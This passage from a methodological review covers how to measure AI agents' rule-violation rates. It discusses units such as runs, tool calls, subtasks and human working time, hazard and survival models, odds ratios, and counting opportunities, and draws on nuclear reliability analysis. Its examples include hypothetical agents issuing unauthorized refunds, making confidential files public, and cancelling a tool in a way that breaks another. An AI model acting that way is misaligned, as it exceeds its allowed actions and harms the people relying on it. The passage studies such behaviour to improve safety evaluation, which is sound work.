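After Bouke merged different names for the same unit, 17 units remained. In 53 of the 102 evaluations, the budget could not serve as exposure, the amount of activity over which risk accumulates. They counted only whole runs, episodes or tasks, or gave no budget in the unit they used. If an evaluation reports only that agents broke a rule in 12% of runs, a reader cannot tell whether each run allowed 5 steps or 500. In 30 evaluations, the budget could serve as exposure because the researchers either varied it or allowed at least five steps. In the other 19, the budget was only a fixed condition, so the results apply to that budget alone.

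Even the 26 evaluations that released at least some of their step-by-step records did not agree on a unit. Nine used the whole run, seven the turn, two the tool call, one the "action", and seven something else, such as time or tokens. Where the records are complete, other researchers could recount the steps in turns or tool calls.

The unit was often hard to identify. A second coder, who had not seen the first coder's answers, examined 30 of the evaluations and chose the same unit in only 50% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.39, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that the coders would have agreed in about 18% of cases by chance. Many disagreements arose because papers reported turns, tool calls and runs interchangeably, so the low agreement is due to unclear papers as well as difficult coding. With only 30 evaluations,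 the true level of agreement could plausibly be between a third and two thirds.

Bouke then tightened the coding rules and rechecked 50 evaluations from their original materials. The unit was among the answers that changed most often. The other 52 evaluations still depend on a single coder, so the counts of 17 units and 53 unusable budgets are approximate. Bouke read 67 of the evaluations in full and relied on partial readings, secondary sources, or abstracts for the rest. The collection is not a random sample of the field.

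Bouke designed the questions for a model that needs a hazard for each step, but some evaluations don't need one. Researchers who only want to know how often whole runs go wrong can reasonably use the run as their unit. The problem arises when someone uses their result to predict the risk of a longer run or compares it with a rate per turn.

Bouke requires researchers to choose the unit in advance and apply it the same way in every condition they compare. With complete logs, researchers can calculate rates in several units afterwards, but if they choose the unit after seeing the results, they can pick the one that favours a particular model. In the hypothetical comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models have the same violation rate per run, but GPT-5.4 looks safer per call.

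The term "tool call" does not define the unit precisely enough, because a call may be a single edit in one scaffold and a block of 30 commands in another. Researchers also need to decide beforehand how to treat calls made by code, the work of second agents, and calls that the scaffold rejects. Badertdinov and Golubev, for instance, include rejected and malformed calls in the total number of calls but exclude them when calculating the share of an agent's actions that are edits or searches. For violations, the treatment of rejected calls depends on whether researchers are measuring what the agent tried to do or what it succeeded in doing, which Bouke's model separates.

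## Subtasks and human working time as steps

People usually delegate work in larger pieces than a tool call or a turn. A customer who asks an airline's agent for a cheaper flight doesn't care how many database lookups that takes. Analysts can instead count subtasks, the parts of such a job that have their own goals. The violation rate then depends less on how much an agent writes and how many calls it makes, but analysts can divide the same run into subtasks in different ways.

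### Where a subtask begins and ends

An analyst can define subtasks from the plan for the task. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a study of failed agent runs, treats each expected tool call as a subtask. The request "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option" then has four subtasks: retrieve the customer's profile, retrieve the bookings, find the cheapest flight, and change the booking. The study then splits the last subtask in two, making five in total, because the agent must judge whether the airline's rules allow the change before making it.

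Suppose the agent changes a ticket that the rules do not allow it to change. The violation rate is one in four under the first division and one in five under the second. The second division also separates the mistake from the violation, because the agent misjudges the rules in the fourth subtask and breaks them in the fifth.

Other researchers end a step when the agent reaches a goal. Under the labelling rules in *Innata-0* (2026), a robot that misses a piece of bread twice and then picks it up has carried out one subtask, because all three grasps had the same goal. But goals can contain smaller goals, as in a kitchen task in *StructRL* (2026), where a robot puts leftovers in a bowl and the bowl in a fridge. The researchers reward one milestone at one setting and three at another, and at finer settings they divide the task into six milestones and then into individual movements. *Post-Training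 on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) illustrates how some branches of an office task divide further than others. If an analyst counts only the smallest subtasks, the most finely divided branch contributes the most to the denominator.

Dividing work by goal can also give different borders than dividing it by procedure. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a person who sets up accounts for two users and checks that each can sign in. The procedure is one loop that runs twice, but dividing by goal gives two subtasks, one per user. The paper also reports another recording in which three tasks were so interleaved that none occupied an unbroken stretch of time, so no single border separated one task from the next.

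Human annotators can make these decisions case by case. For *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators assigned every step of a coding run to a stage of the work, such as installing software or fixing the code. In *AgentPProf*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2026) then had an AI model divide 405 of these runs without seeing the human labels. The model scored 0.48 for placing borders exactly where the annotators had, where 1 means every border matches. Most of the disagreement arose because the model divided the runs more finely, into 4,496 segments compared with the annotators' 2,948 stages. If each run contained one violation, 14% of the annotators' stages would contain a violation, compared with 9% of the model's segments.

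Agreement can be much higher when labellers work from a given list of subgoals. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, labellers agreed on which subgoal each step served with a Cohen's kappa of 0.987. But a list written in advance leaves out unplanned work, and violations may well occur there. For example, a sensible plan for asking Alex Turner where to find a repository would not have included renaming an account.

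### What a rate per subtask gains and hides

An agent that struggles takes more steps, which can make it look safer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If the agent breaks a rule once in either case, its violation rate per operation is 5% over twenty operations and 1.25% over eighty. If the task has five subtasks, the rate per subtask is 20% in both cases.

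The weight of a subtask also varies less. Zheng and colleagues examined three failed attempts to set up a code server, in which work on login problems accounted for 21% of the agents' operations, 37% of the time and 46% of the tokens. An analyst who counts the login work as one subtask per run doesn't have to choose among those weights.

The drawback is that a subtask can contain any number of chances to break a rule. The agents in those runs kept trying variants of the same connection. If each try had an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of a violation in a subtask would be 1% with one try and 26% with 30. The rate per subtask would then mostly reflect how often the agent had to retry.

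An agent can also complete a subtask in a way that breaks a rule of the wider task. In an example from the office-work paper, an agent that must cut software spending cancels a cheap, rarely used tool. This closes the budget gap but breaks a connection that another tool needs. An analyst who checks each subtask only against its own goal would record this as a success.

### Human working time as a stand-in

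Researchers who cannot agree on where one subtask ends and the next begins can measure a task's size by how long a person needs to complete it. A task with more subtasks usually takes longer, so human working time is a rough proxy for the number of subtasks. It also doesn't depend on how many words, calls or retries an agent uses.

METR measures its time horizons in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks that they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for two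 hours.

METR counts toward a task's length only work that people could not easily split up and do in parallel, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate. On a broader set of jobs, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising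 Tides* (2026) found no particularly steep relationship between a task's duration and AI success.

### A constant chance of failure per human-minute

In 2025, Ord proposed a constant-hazard model that treats each minute of human working time as a step. The rationale is that the model would hold if longer tasks only contained more equal subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, and the agent had to succeed at all of them.

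The model also avoids the problem of where to draw the borders between subtasks, because any division of the same total time gives the same probability of success. In Ord's example, an analyst could treat an hour of work as one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of completing the hour has an 89% chance of completing each 10-minute task, since 0.89^6 is about 0.5.

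Ord tested the constant-hazard model by comparing the 80% and 50% horizons. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human results fitted less well. People succeeded about 50% of the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

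### Weibull fits and a falling hazard

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. Under this curve, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is

exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

The scale *s* sets how long the agent lasts, and the shape *k* determines whether the hazard stays constant (*k* = 1), falls (*k* < 1) or rises (*k* > 1) as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.37 for humans and, as Zhao reports, between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. At *k* = 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% each time the elapsed time doubles.

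Ord was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. This table compares two agents, each with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Length of task | Success if *k* = 1 | Success if *k* = 0.6 |
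|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

At 99% reliability, the first agent could handle tasks of about 52 seconds and the second only about 3 seconds. Such extreme figures depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that METR's usual curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

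### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

METR's data record whether each run succeeded, not when a failed run went wrong. The "survival curve" therefore combines results from different tasks, ordered from short to long. Nobody has observed the hazard falling during a run in these data. Zhao's reply in November 2026 concerns what the curve can show about events inside a task.

Tasks may differ in difficulty per minute. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, and that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 240 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes.

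| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 50% | almost 0% | 25% |

An analyst who saw only the averages would calculate a hazard of about 1.5% per minute between 15 and 30 minutes and 0.3% per minute between two and four hours. The hazard appears to fall because almost all the successes on long tasks come from easy ones. Zhao showed that a mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. The same holds for METR's log-logistic curve when its slope is 1 or less.

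Zhao then asked which hazards inside a task could produce a given curve. In this model, each task has a difficulty *Z*, and the chance of success is exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*), where *k* now describes a single task. Averaging over tasks with different values of *Z* can make the fitted shape lower than the true *k* but never higher. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore a lower bound on the true *k*, which could be 0.6, with a falling hazard, but could equally be 1 or 2.

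The effect can be large. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied widely in difficulty, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.532, lower than Hamilton's range for leading models. The human figure of 0.37 could be low for the same reason, especially since the human data also mix people of different ability.

### What repeated runs add

In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if task length alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would contain only successes or only failures, but 83% did.

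Zhao used this agreement to estimate *k*. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total hazard as one two-hour run of equal difficulty, so the chance that both one-hour runs succeed should equal the chance that the two-hour run succeeds. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 71% of the time for easy tasks and 0.4% of the time for hard ones. The average is 36%, which matches the table's figure for a single two-hour run.

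If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so one two-hour task is riskier than two one-hour tasks. A single task with the same risk as two one-hour tasks is therefore shorter than two hours. At *k* = 2 it is 41% longer than one hour, while at *k* = 0.6, where the hazard falls, it is more than three hours long.

For the five frontier models in METR's first release, Zhao's estimates put the matching task only 18% to 35% longer, implying a steeply rising hazard. The 95% intervals all stayed below a doubling. Results from the second release were weaker. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten frontier models had an interval that excluded a constant hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses of either release gave an interval that excluded both constant and rising hazards, so the repeated runs provide no clear evidence for the falling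 hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred.

These estimates assume that runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. If a server fault ruins several runs launched together, their shared failure looks like a difference between tasks and pushes the estimate towards a rising hazard. Zhao therefore compared runs from batches at least an hour apart, although this does not remove faults that persist across batches.

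The method also assumes that success follows a log-logistic curve, which fits poorly with Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. When Zhao tried a more flexible curve, the intervals became too wide to tell whether the hazard was rising or falling.

### Is a long task a short task continued?

Even a perfect estimate of *k* would describe the hazard within a task only under what Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Under this assumption, a task carries the same hazard as an opening stretch of equal length in a longer task. For example, the first hour of an eight-hour task would be as risky as a one-hour task of equal difficulty.

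METR's data cannot test this, because each task has only one length, but there is reason to doubt it. A task that takes a few minutes might be looking up a fact, while one that takes several hours might be debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. The first few minutes of debugging are unlikely to resemble looking up a fact.

Without the assumption, a *k* above 1 means only that the total risk of failure grows faster than human working time. This could happen because mistakes build up during each run or because longer tasks are harder from the start. Zhao suggests cutting off the same task at several lengths and running each version repeatedly, which would let researchers compare the first hour of a long task with the whole of a short one.

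### From task failure to violations

Ord, Hamilton and Zhao all studied task failure, not rule violations. Their dispute still matters for violations because averaging over different tasks affects any kind of event in the same way. Researchers should therefore repeat each task and compare its runs.

The estimates themselves do not carry over to rule violations. An agent must complete every necessary subtask to finish a task, but it can break a particular rule only when it has an opportunity to do so. Human working time is a poor guide to the number of those opportunities. Eight hours of debugging may involve no payments, while a person might pay 50 invoices in half an hour.

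Retries also affect task success and safety differently. Shen and colleagues point out that an agent can often recover from a missed task requirement by trying again, whereas breaking a safety constraint may do permanent damage. A retry can therefore turn a failure into a success, but it also gives the agent another chance to break a constraint. An agent can also break a rule and complete the task in the same run, so a high success rate does not imply a low violation rate.

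An advantage of studying violations is that the log usually shows when they happened. Bogdanov and colleagues could date each agent's first early claim to a particular step, so they could estimate a separate baseline hazard for each step. Researchers who date violations this way can follow the hazard within runs without the prefix assumption, but they still have to allow for differences between tasks.

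## What happens to a rate when the unit changes

An analyst who has logged every tool call can calculate the hazard of a turn or a whole run from the hazards of the calls within it. Changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two agents or make a steady risk look like a rising one.

### From small steps to large ones

Suppose a turn contains three tool calls with hazards of 1%, 2% and 5%. The agent gets through the turn without a violation only if it gets through all three calls, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 92.2%. The hazard for the turn is the remaining 7.8%. If a large step consists of several small steps with hazards *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, its hazard is

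*H* = 1 − ∏(1 − *h*ⱼ)

where ∏ stands for the product over all the small steps. The formula doesn't require independent steps, because each hazard is already conditional on there having been no violation so far.

Independence matters when an analyst puts one overall rate into the formula. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) considers an agent that runs all day and has a 5% chance of an unsafe outcome in each task. Over 50 independent tasks, the chance of at least one unsafe outcome exceeds 92%. But the overall rate could also be 5% if one installation in twenty had a faulty configuration that caused an unsafe outcome in every task, and the others never had one. The chance over 50 tasks would still be 5%, because an installation that completed its first task safely would have a hazard of zero afterwards.

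Adding the hazards gives nearly the right answer when they are small. This table compares the sum with the exact result for 20 calls.

| Hazard per call | Sum over 20 calls | Exact hazard over 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.98% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 64% |
| 10% | 200% | 88% |

For small sums, the proportional error is about half the sum, so a sum of 10% is about 5% too high. The quantity −ln(1 − *h*) adds up exactly for hazards of any size, because logarithms turn products into sums. For a call with a hazard of 10%, this quantity is 0.105. Five such calls total 0.527, which converts back to a hazard of 41%.

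The product formula applies to a large step that the agent works through to the end. If each call has a constant hazard *e* of a violation and a constant chance *s* of finishing the task, the model in Bouke gives the chance of a violation within *m* calls as

*e*/(*e* + *s*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *s*)^*m*]

Early endings make little difference when the chances of a violation and of an early ending are both small on each call. If each is 1%, the chance of a violation over five calls is 4.8%, compared with 4.9% from the product formula.

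### Dividing by the average number of steps

Published results often give only a rate per run, and a reader who wants a rate per call may divide it by the average number of calls. This estimate is close if violations are rare and every call carries the same risk, but it can be badly wrong if violations are common and runs differ in length.

Suppose each call has a 1% hazard, half the runs last 10 calls, and the other half last 190. About 10% of the short runs and 85% of the long ones contain a violation, or 47% of all runs. Dividing by the average length of 100 calls gives 0.47% per call, less than half the true hazard. Solving the exact formula for a run of 100 calls gives 0.64%, which is still too low. Beyond a certain length, extra calls add little to the share of runs with a violation, because most of those runs already contain one.

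When runs stop at the first violation, dividing violations by the call limit understates the rate per call. An agent with a 10% chance of breaking the rule on each call and a limit of ten calls breaks it in 65% of runs, but averages only 6.5 calls per run because so many runs end early. Dividing violations by the calls actually made gives the correct 10%, whereas dividing by the limit gives 6.5%.

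There are also two ways to average over runs. If one run has one violation in 10 calls and another has one in 190, the pooled rate is two in 200, or 1%, while the average of the two runs' rates is 5.3%. A few very long runs can dominate a pooled rate. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, pools human interventions, dividing their total number by the total number of steps.

### Two agents that change places

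In a simple example, agents A and B each do 100 runs. Agent A makes 80 calls per run and agent B makes 20, and no run contains more than one violation.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 8 | 4 |
| Total calls | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations per run | 8% | 4% |
| Violations per call | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Agent A's violation rate is twice agent B's per run but half agent B's per call, because A has twice as many violations and four times as many calls over the same number of runs. The ranking reverses whenever the ratio of A's calls to B's is larger than the ratio of A's violations to B's. With so few violations, either difference could easily be due to chance. But more data would not settle the ranking. If the rates stayed the same over ten times as many runs, chance could not plausibly explain either difference, and A would still be worse per run and better per call.

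If both agents did the same jobs, an employer who delegates whole jobs should prefer agent B, since fewer of its jobs involve a violation. If agent B had only been given shorter jobs, the rate per call would be the better guide. Agent B would break the rule in about 15% of 80-call runs, nearly twice as often as agent A, assuming that agent B's rate of 0.2% per call stayed the same in longer runs.

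In the results of *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), changing the unit from a run to a step reverses which of two versions of a model has the higher rate, though the rate counts collisions rather than broken rules. The small model, Qwen3.5-4B, steered a robot through a simulated city. One version worked from a prompt alone, while the other had learned to imitate an expert's choices. The prompted version had 9.2 collisions per run and the trained version 5.3. But the prompted version advanced only 0.62 metres per step, compared with 2.08 for the trained one, so it needed far more steps to cover the same ground. The published averages imply about 0.11 collisions per step for the prompted version and 0.14 for the trained one.

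The prompted version looks safer per step mainly because each step achieves so little. It had 17.8 collisions per 100 metres of progress, compared with 6.7 for the trained version, and it reached its destination in 25% of runs, compared with 87.5%. When agents differ in how much they do at each step, a measure of useful work, such as distance covered or tasks completed, can therefore be a better basis for comparison than steps.

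*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting at which steps violations occur, how often a run contains any and, where feasible, the number of steps until the first one. A reader who has the rate per run, the rate per call and the number of calls in each run can spot a reversal like the one between agents A and B.

### A steady risk that looks like a rising one

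The unit can also change how the hazard appears to develop during a run. If an agent has a constant 2% hazard at every tool call but makes more calls per turn as it becomes familiar with the task, its hazard per turn rises.

| Turns | Calls per turn | Hazard per call | Hazard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 11–20 | 2 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 21–30 | 3 | 2% | 5.9% |

A chart of violations by turn would show the hazard almost tripling, although the agent is no more likely to break the rule at its last call than at its first. Conversely, if the agent had a constant 6% hazard per turn, its average hazard per call would fall from 6% to about 2% as the number of calls per turn rose from one to three.

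To tell these cases apart, an analyst can compare turns with the same number of calls at different points in the run. If single-call turns are as safe late in the run as early on, the rise in the per-turn rate comes from the growing number of calls. The rate can also rise because of when opportunities occur, even if every turn contains one call.

A very coarse unit hides how risk changes during a run. Bogdanov and colleagues' experiment on early claims, which measured lapses in consistency rather than violations, found similar totals for two models. The researchers classified the reasons for 1,363 early claims by GPT-OSS-20B and 1,183 by Devstral-Small-2505. GPT-OSS-20B's claims were concentrated at the start, whereas Devstral-Small-2505 had a second period of high risk late in the run. A count per run would largely hide this difference, even though shortening the runs would help far more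 with Devstral-Small-2505.

### Choosing a time scale

Engineers and medical statisticians met this problem long before AI agents. *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (Duchesne and Lawless, 2000) gives the example of an aircraft, whose wear could depend on its age, its flight hours or its number of landings. A short-haul aircraft makes many landings in relatively few flight hours, so it can be old by landings but young by flight hours. Tokens, calls and turns are likewise alternative measures of how far an agent has gone.

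One approach is to look for the scale on which failures follow the simplest pattern. *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing* (Farewell and Cox, 1979) proposed a model for tests that record failures on several scales at once, with the aim of finding a single scale that explains them. A scale on which an agent's hazard is constant would be especially convenient, because the constant-hazard formula would then work for runs of any length.

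The best scale may combine several measures. Duchesne's *On a Class of Simple Lifetime Regression Models* discusses "collapsible" models, in which a second measure of use, such as a miner's exposure to asbestos dust, serves as an alternative measure of age. In such a model, accumulated risk depends only on the combined total. For example, if an agent's risk depended only on its calls plus its tokens in thousands, a run with 40 calls and 10,000 tokens would carry the same risk as one with 20 calls and 30,000 tokens. An analyst could check this by comparing runs that reach the same total in different ways.

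In the simulated city, thinking time matters more than the number of decisions. Pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while the model thinks, so a slow model can be hit before it acts. Across eight models, average response time multiplied by the average number of decisions accounted for 93% of the variation in collisions per run, compared with 78% for response time alone. In the hardest setting, the models averaged 40.7 collisions per run, but only 3.3 when Xu and colleagues froze the city while they were thinking. The prompts for the two conditions also differed, so the freeze may not explain the whole gap. But about 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while the model was thinking.

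The right scale depends on how the violation happens. Thinking time would be a poor scale for a rule against deleting files, since an agent cannot delete anything until it acts. An analyst who tries many scales on the same runs may find one that fits well by luck. Bouke's requirement to fix the unit in advance guards against this. A compromise is to choose the scale on one set of runs and test it on another.

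### Why odds ratios depend on the unit

Researchers often want to know how much a condition, such as a different prompt, raises the risk of a violation. Many use logistic regression, which gives the answer as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If one agent has a 10% hazard per call and another has 20%, their odds are 0.111 and 0.25, and the odds ratio is 2.25.

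The odds ratio changes if the analyst uses longer steps, even though neither agent has changed.

| Length of a step | Hazards of the two agents | Ratio of hazards | Odds ratio | Ratio of −log(1 − *h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 10% and 20% | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.12 |
| 5 calls | 41% and 67% | 1.64 | 2.96 | 2.12 |
| 20 calls | 88% and 99% | 1.13 | 11.9 | 2.12 |

As steps get longer, both hazards approach 100%, so their ratio shrinks towards 1. But the odds ratio grows, because the second agent's chance of avoiding a violation falls much faster than the first agent's. Two teams could study the same agents, one measuring hazard per call and the other per run, and report effects that seem to conflict. Only the ratio of −log(1 − *h*) stays the same, because it compares two totals that both grow in proportion to the number of calls.

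*The Complementary Log-Log Model for Continuous-Time Processes*, a chapter from a survival analysis textbook, describes the same problem with human data. Switching from person-months to person-years fundamentally changes a logistic model, so its coefficients are not comparable across intervals of different length.

Bogdanov and colleagues used logistic regression with one row of data for each step. They told some agents to act as a child and others as an adult, and the odds of claiming the smaller reward at any given step were 8.65 times as high for the child persona. This odds ratio is specific to the steps they used. If the adult persona had a 1% hazard of claiming the smaller reward at every step, the same difference in behaviour would give an odds ratio of about 10 for blocks of five steps and 19 for the whole 20-step run.

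When violations are rare, the odds ratio barely changes with the unit. With hazards of 0.1% and 0.2% per call, it is 2.00 for single calls and 2.01 for blocks of five. *Logistic regression in survival analysis* (1985) likewise reports that logistic estimates from grouped event times are often close to those from the standard survival model.

### The complementary log-log model

Prentice and Gloeckler (1978), in *Regression Analysis of Grouped Survival Data with Application to Breast Cancer Data*, proposed a model that avoids this dependence on the unit. They adapted the proportional hazards model, which assumes that a condition multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every moment, to data in which each event time is known only to within an interval. If *h*₀ is the hazard at a step without the condition, the hazard *h* with it satisfies

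1 − *h* = (1 − *h*₀)^*θ*

In the table, *θ* is 2.12, since 0.9 to the power 2.12 is 0.8. Multiplying this equation over several steps leaves *θ* unchanged, even if *h*₀ differs from step to step. The name "complementary log-log" comes from the transformation log(−log(1 − *h*)), under which the condition adds log *θ*.

This model can also handle turns with different numbers of calls. If a turn contains *m* calls of equal risk, the turn's transformed hazard is log *m* higher than a single call's. An analyst can include log *m* as a variable and estimate its coefficient. A coefficient near 1 suggests that risk accumulates with each call, while one near 0 suggests that a turn has the same risk however many calls it contains.

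The logistic model still suits events that can happen only at separate points. Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, gives the example of couples trying to conceive, with time measured in menstrual cycles. An agent that makes exactly one choice per step, as in the experiment on early claims, is similar. The complementary log-log model is better for turns that contain several calls, or minutes that contain several turns. Rodríguez notes that researchers use the logistic model much more often, probably because it is better known and more software supports it.

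The stability of *θ* depends on the proportional-hazards assumption. Suppose one agent accumulates risk three times as fast as another during its first ten calls and at the same rate as the other during the next ten. If the other agent's risk is spread evenly over the 20 calls, the ratio of their total risks is 2. If three quarters of that agent's risk falls in the second half, the ratio is 1.5. The result then depends on the unit again, and the analyst should let *θ* vary over the run. State-dependent escalation in only one agent would break the assumption this way. So would hidden differences between runs, like the unknown gene in the trial described by Bartlett and colleagues.

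Longer steps also make it harder to handle runs that stop partway through one. Rodríguez explains that such a subject must leave the data at the end of the previous interval, because nobody knows whether it would have survived all of the current one. Suppose every run has a limit of 37 calls and the analyst uses blocks of ten. Runs without a violation then contribute three complete blocks. If the analyst still counts violations at calls 31 to 37, the fourth block contains only runs that broke the rule, so its hazard appears to be 100%. The analyst can avoid this by ending the analysis at call 30 or defining a final block of seven calls.

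### Starting a violation and staying in it

A violation may last for one step or for hundreds, so counting every step spent in violation can give a very different result from counting only the starts. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) measured both for models that control simulated robot arms. It checked 22,500 runs against physical safety limits, with each control step lasting a twentieth of a second. One limit was 200 newtons of contact force, and another was 5 millimetres of displacement for objects that the robot had no reason to move. This table gives the results for LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks.

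| | Excessive force | Displaced object |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Median share of steps in violation, within those runs | 0.8% | 31.1% |
| Median longest unbroken violation | 1 step | 42 steps |

In a second set of tasks, set in simulated kitchens, the median longest violation lasted 4 steps for force and 47 for displacement. A hard impact ends almost at once, while an object the robot has knocked aside usually stays out of place even if the robot makes no further mistake.

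On LIBERO, excessive force starts in more runs than displacement does, but displacement occurs in far more steps. Multiplying the table's first two rows suggests that about 3% of all steps involve a displaced object and 0.1% involve excessive force. These shares are rough because they use medians instead of means.

The results for brief violations also depend on how long a violation must last before it counts. When Fan, Xu and colleagues required the force to stay above the limit for two consecutive steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO disappeared, compared with 30% in the kitchens. A hard impact can do damage in a twentieth of a second, so they kept peak force as their main measure.

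Xu and colleagues count a violation when it starts in their simulated city. Entering the roadway illegally is one violation however long the robot stays there, and an oil patch counts once and can't count again until the robot has moved 4.5 metres away. Without such rules, a slow robot would be charged with more violations than a fast one for the same mistake.

Software agents can also remain in violation. Suppose an agent makes a confidential file public at turn 10 of a 100-turn run and private again at turn 50. The file is public for 40 turns, so 40% of turns are in violation, but the agent started only one violation. It could not have made the file public during the 40 turns that began with the file already public. That leaves 60 opportunities, so the rate of starting a violation is one in 60, or 1.7%, instead of one in 100.

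The rate at which violations start is the better measure of the agent's decisions, but the harm may depend on how long each violation lasts. If an outsider had a 1% chance of finding the file during each turn, the chance of a leak over 40 turns would be 33%. An analyst therefore needs to know the turns at which each violation began and ended.

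## Counting only the steps at which a violation was possible

An agent that has already made a file public cannot make it public again, so in the last example it could have started a violation on only 60 of the 100 turns. Many rules can be broken on far fewer turns. A ban on paying invoices without approval can be broken only when there is an invoice to pay, and a coding agent may never handle one.

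A step is an opportunity to break a particular rule if it meets three conditions:

- The rule is in force and covers the situation.
- The environment would carry out an action that breaks the rule.
- The agent has the tools, permissions and information it needs to request that action in that step.

Suppose a support agent must not refund more than $500 without a manager's approval. In a run of 30 turns, two customers ask for larger refunds, and the agent handles each request in a single turn. The payment system is down when the second customer asks, so the run has only one opportunity for a violation. A researcher who also counts blocked attempts would count two opportunities, because the agent could still try to issue the second refund.

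*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an opportunity in much the same way. An agent has an "unsafe opportunity" in a given state if it can execute at least one action that is not authorized.

### Errors and opportunities in nuclear power plants

Human reliability analysis used this idea long before AI agents existed. The field estimates how often people make mistakes in places such as nuclear power plant control rooms. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final version 1983), Swain and Guttmann calculate the probability of a human error by dividing the number of times people make a particular mistake by the number of chances they had to make it.

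Plants record errors but seldom record opportunities for error, so analysts have to estimate the denominator of an error rate. Voska and O'Brien (1984), in *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports*, multiplied the number of times a year that staff perform a task by the number of similar pieces of equipment. They then added up the years of operation at similar plants, excluding shutdowns. The errors they studied included failing to return an emergency cooling system to its normal setting after a test and draining the wrong tank of emergency cooling water.

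| | System left in the wrong state | Wrong tank drained |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities per plant per year | 25 | 8 |
| Opportunities at all similar plants | 1,732 | 479 |
| Errors found | 1 | 1 |
| Errors per opportunity | 0.058% | 0.21% |
| Errors per year of operation | 1 in 69 | 1 in 60 |

The two errors were about equally frequent per year of operation, but draining the wrong tank was almost four times as likely per opportunity. With only one error of each type, chance could easily explain that difference. The denominators are also rough, because an experienced operator estimated the number of opportunities per year at one plant and Voska and O'Brien applied that estimate to more than 20. They still preferred this method to that of an earlier study, which had divided all operator errors by hours of operation, because a rate per hour does not give the risk of any specific action.

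Analysts still work this way. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes a Korean project that sorts operators' work into 22 types of task, such as reading a value or closing a valve, and gives each type its own list of possible errors. An operator who has to close a valve can forget to do so, choose the wrong valve or turn it the wrong way, but an operator who only has to check an alarm can't turn anything the wrong way.

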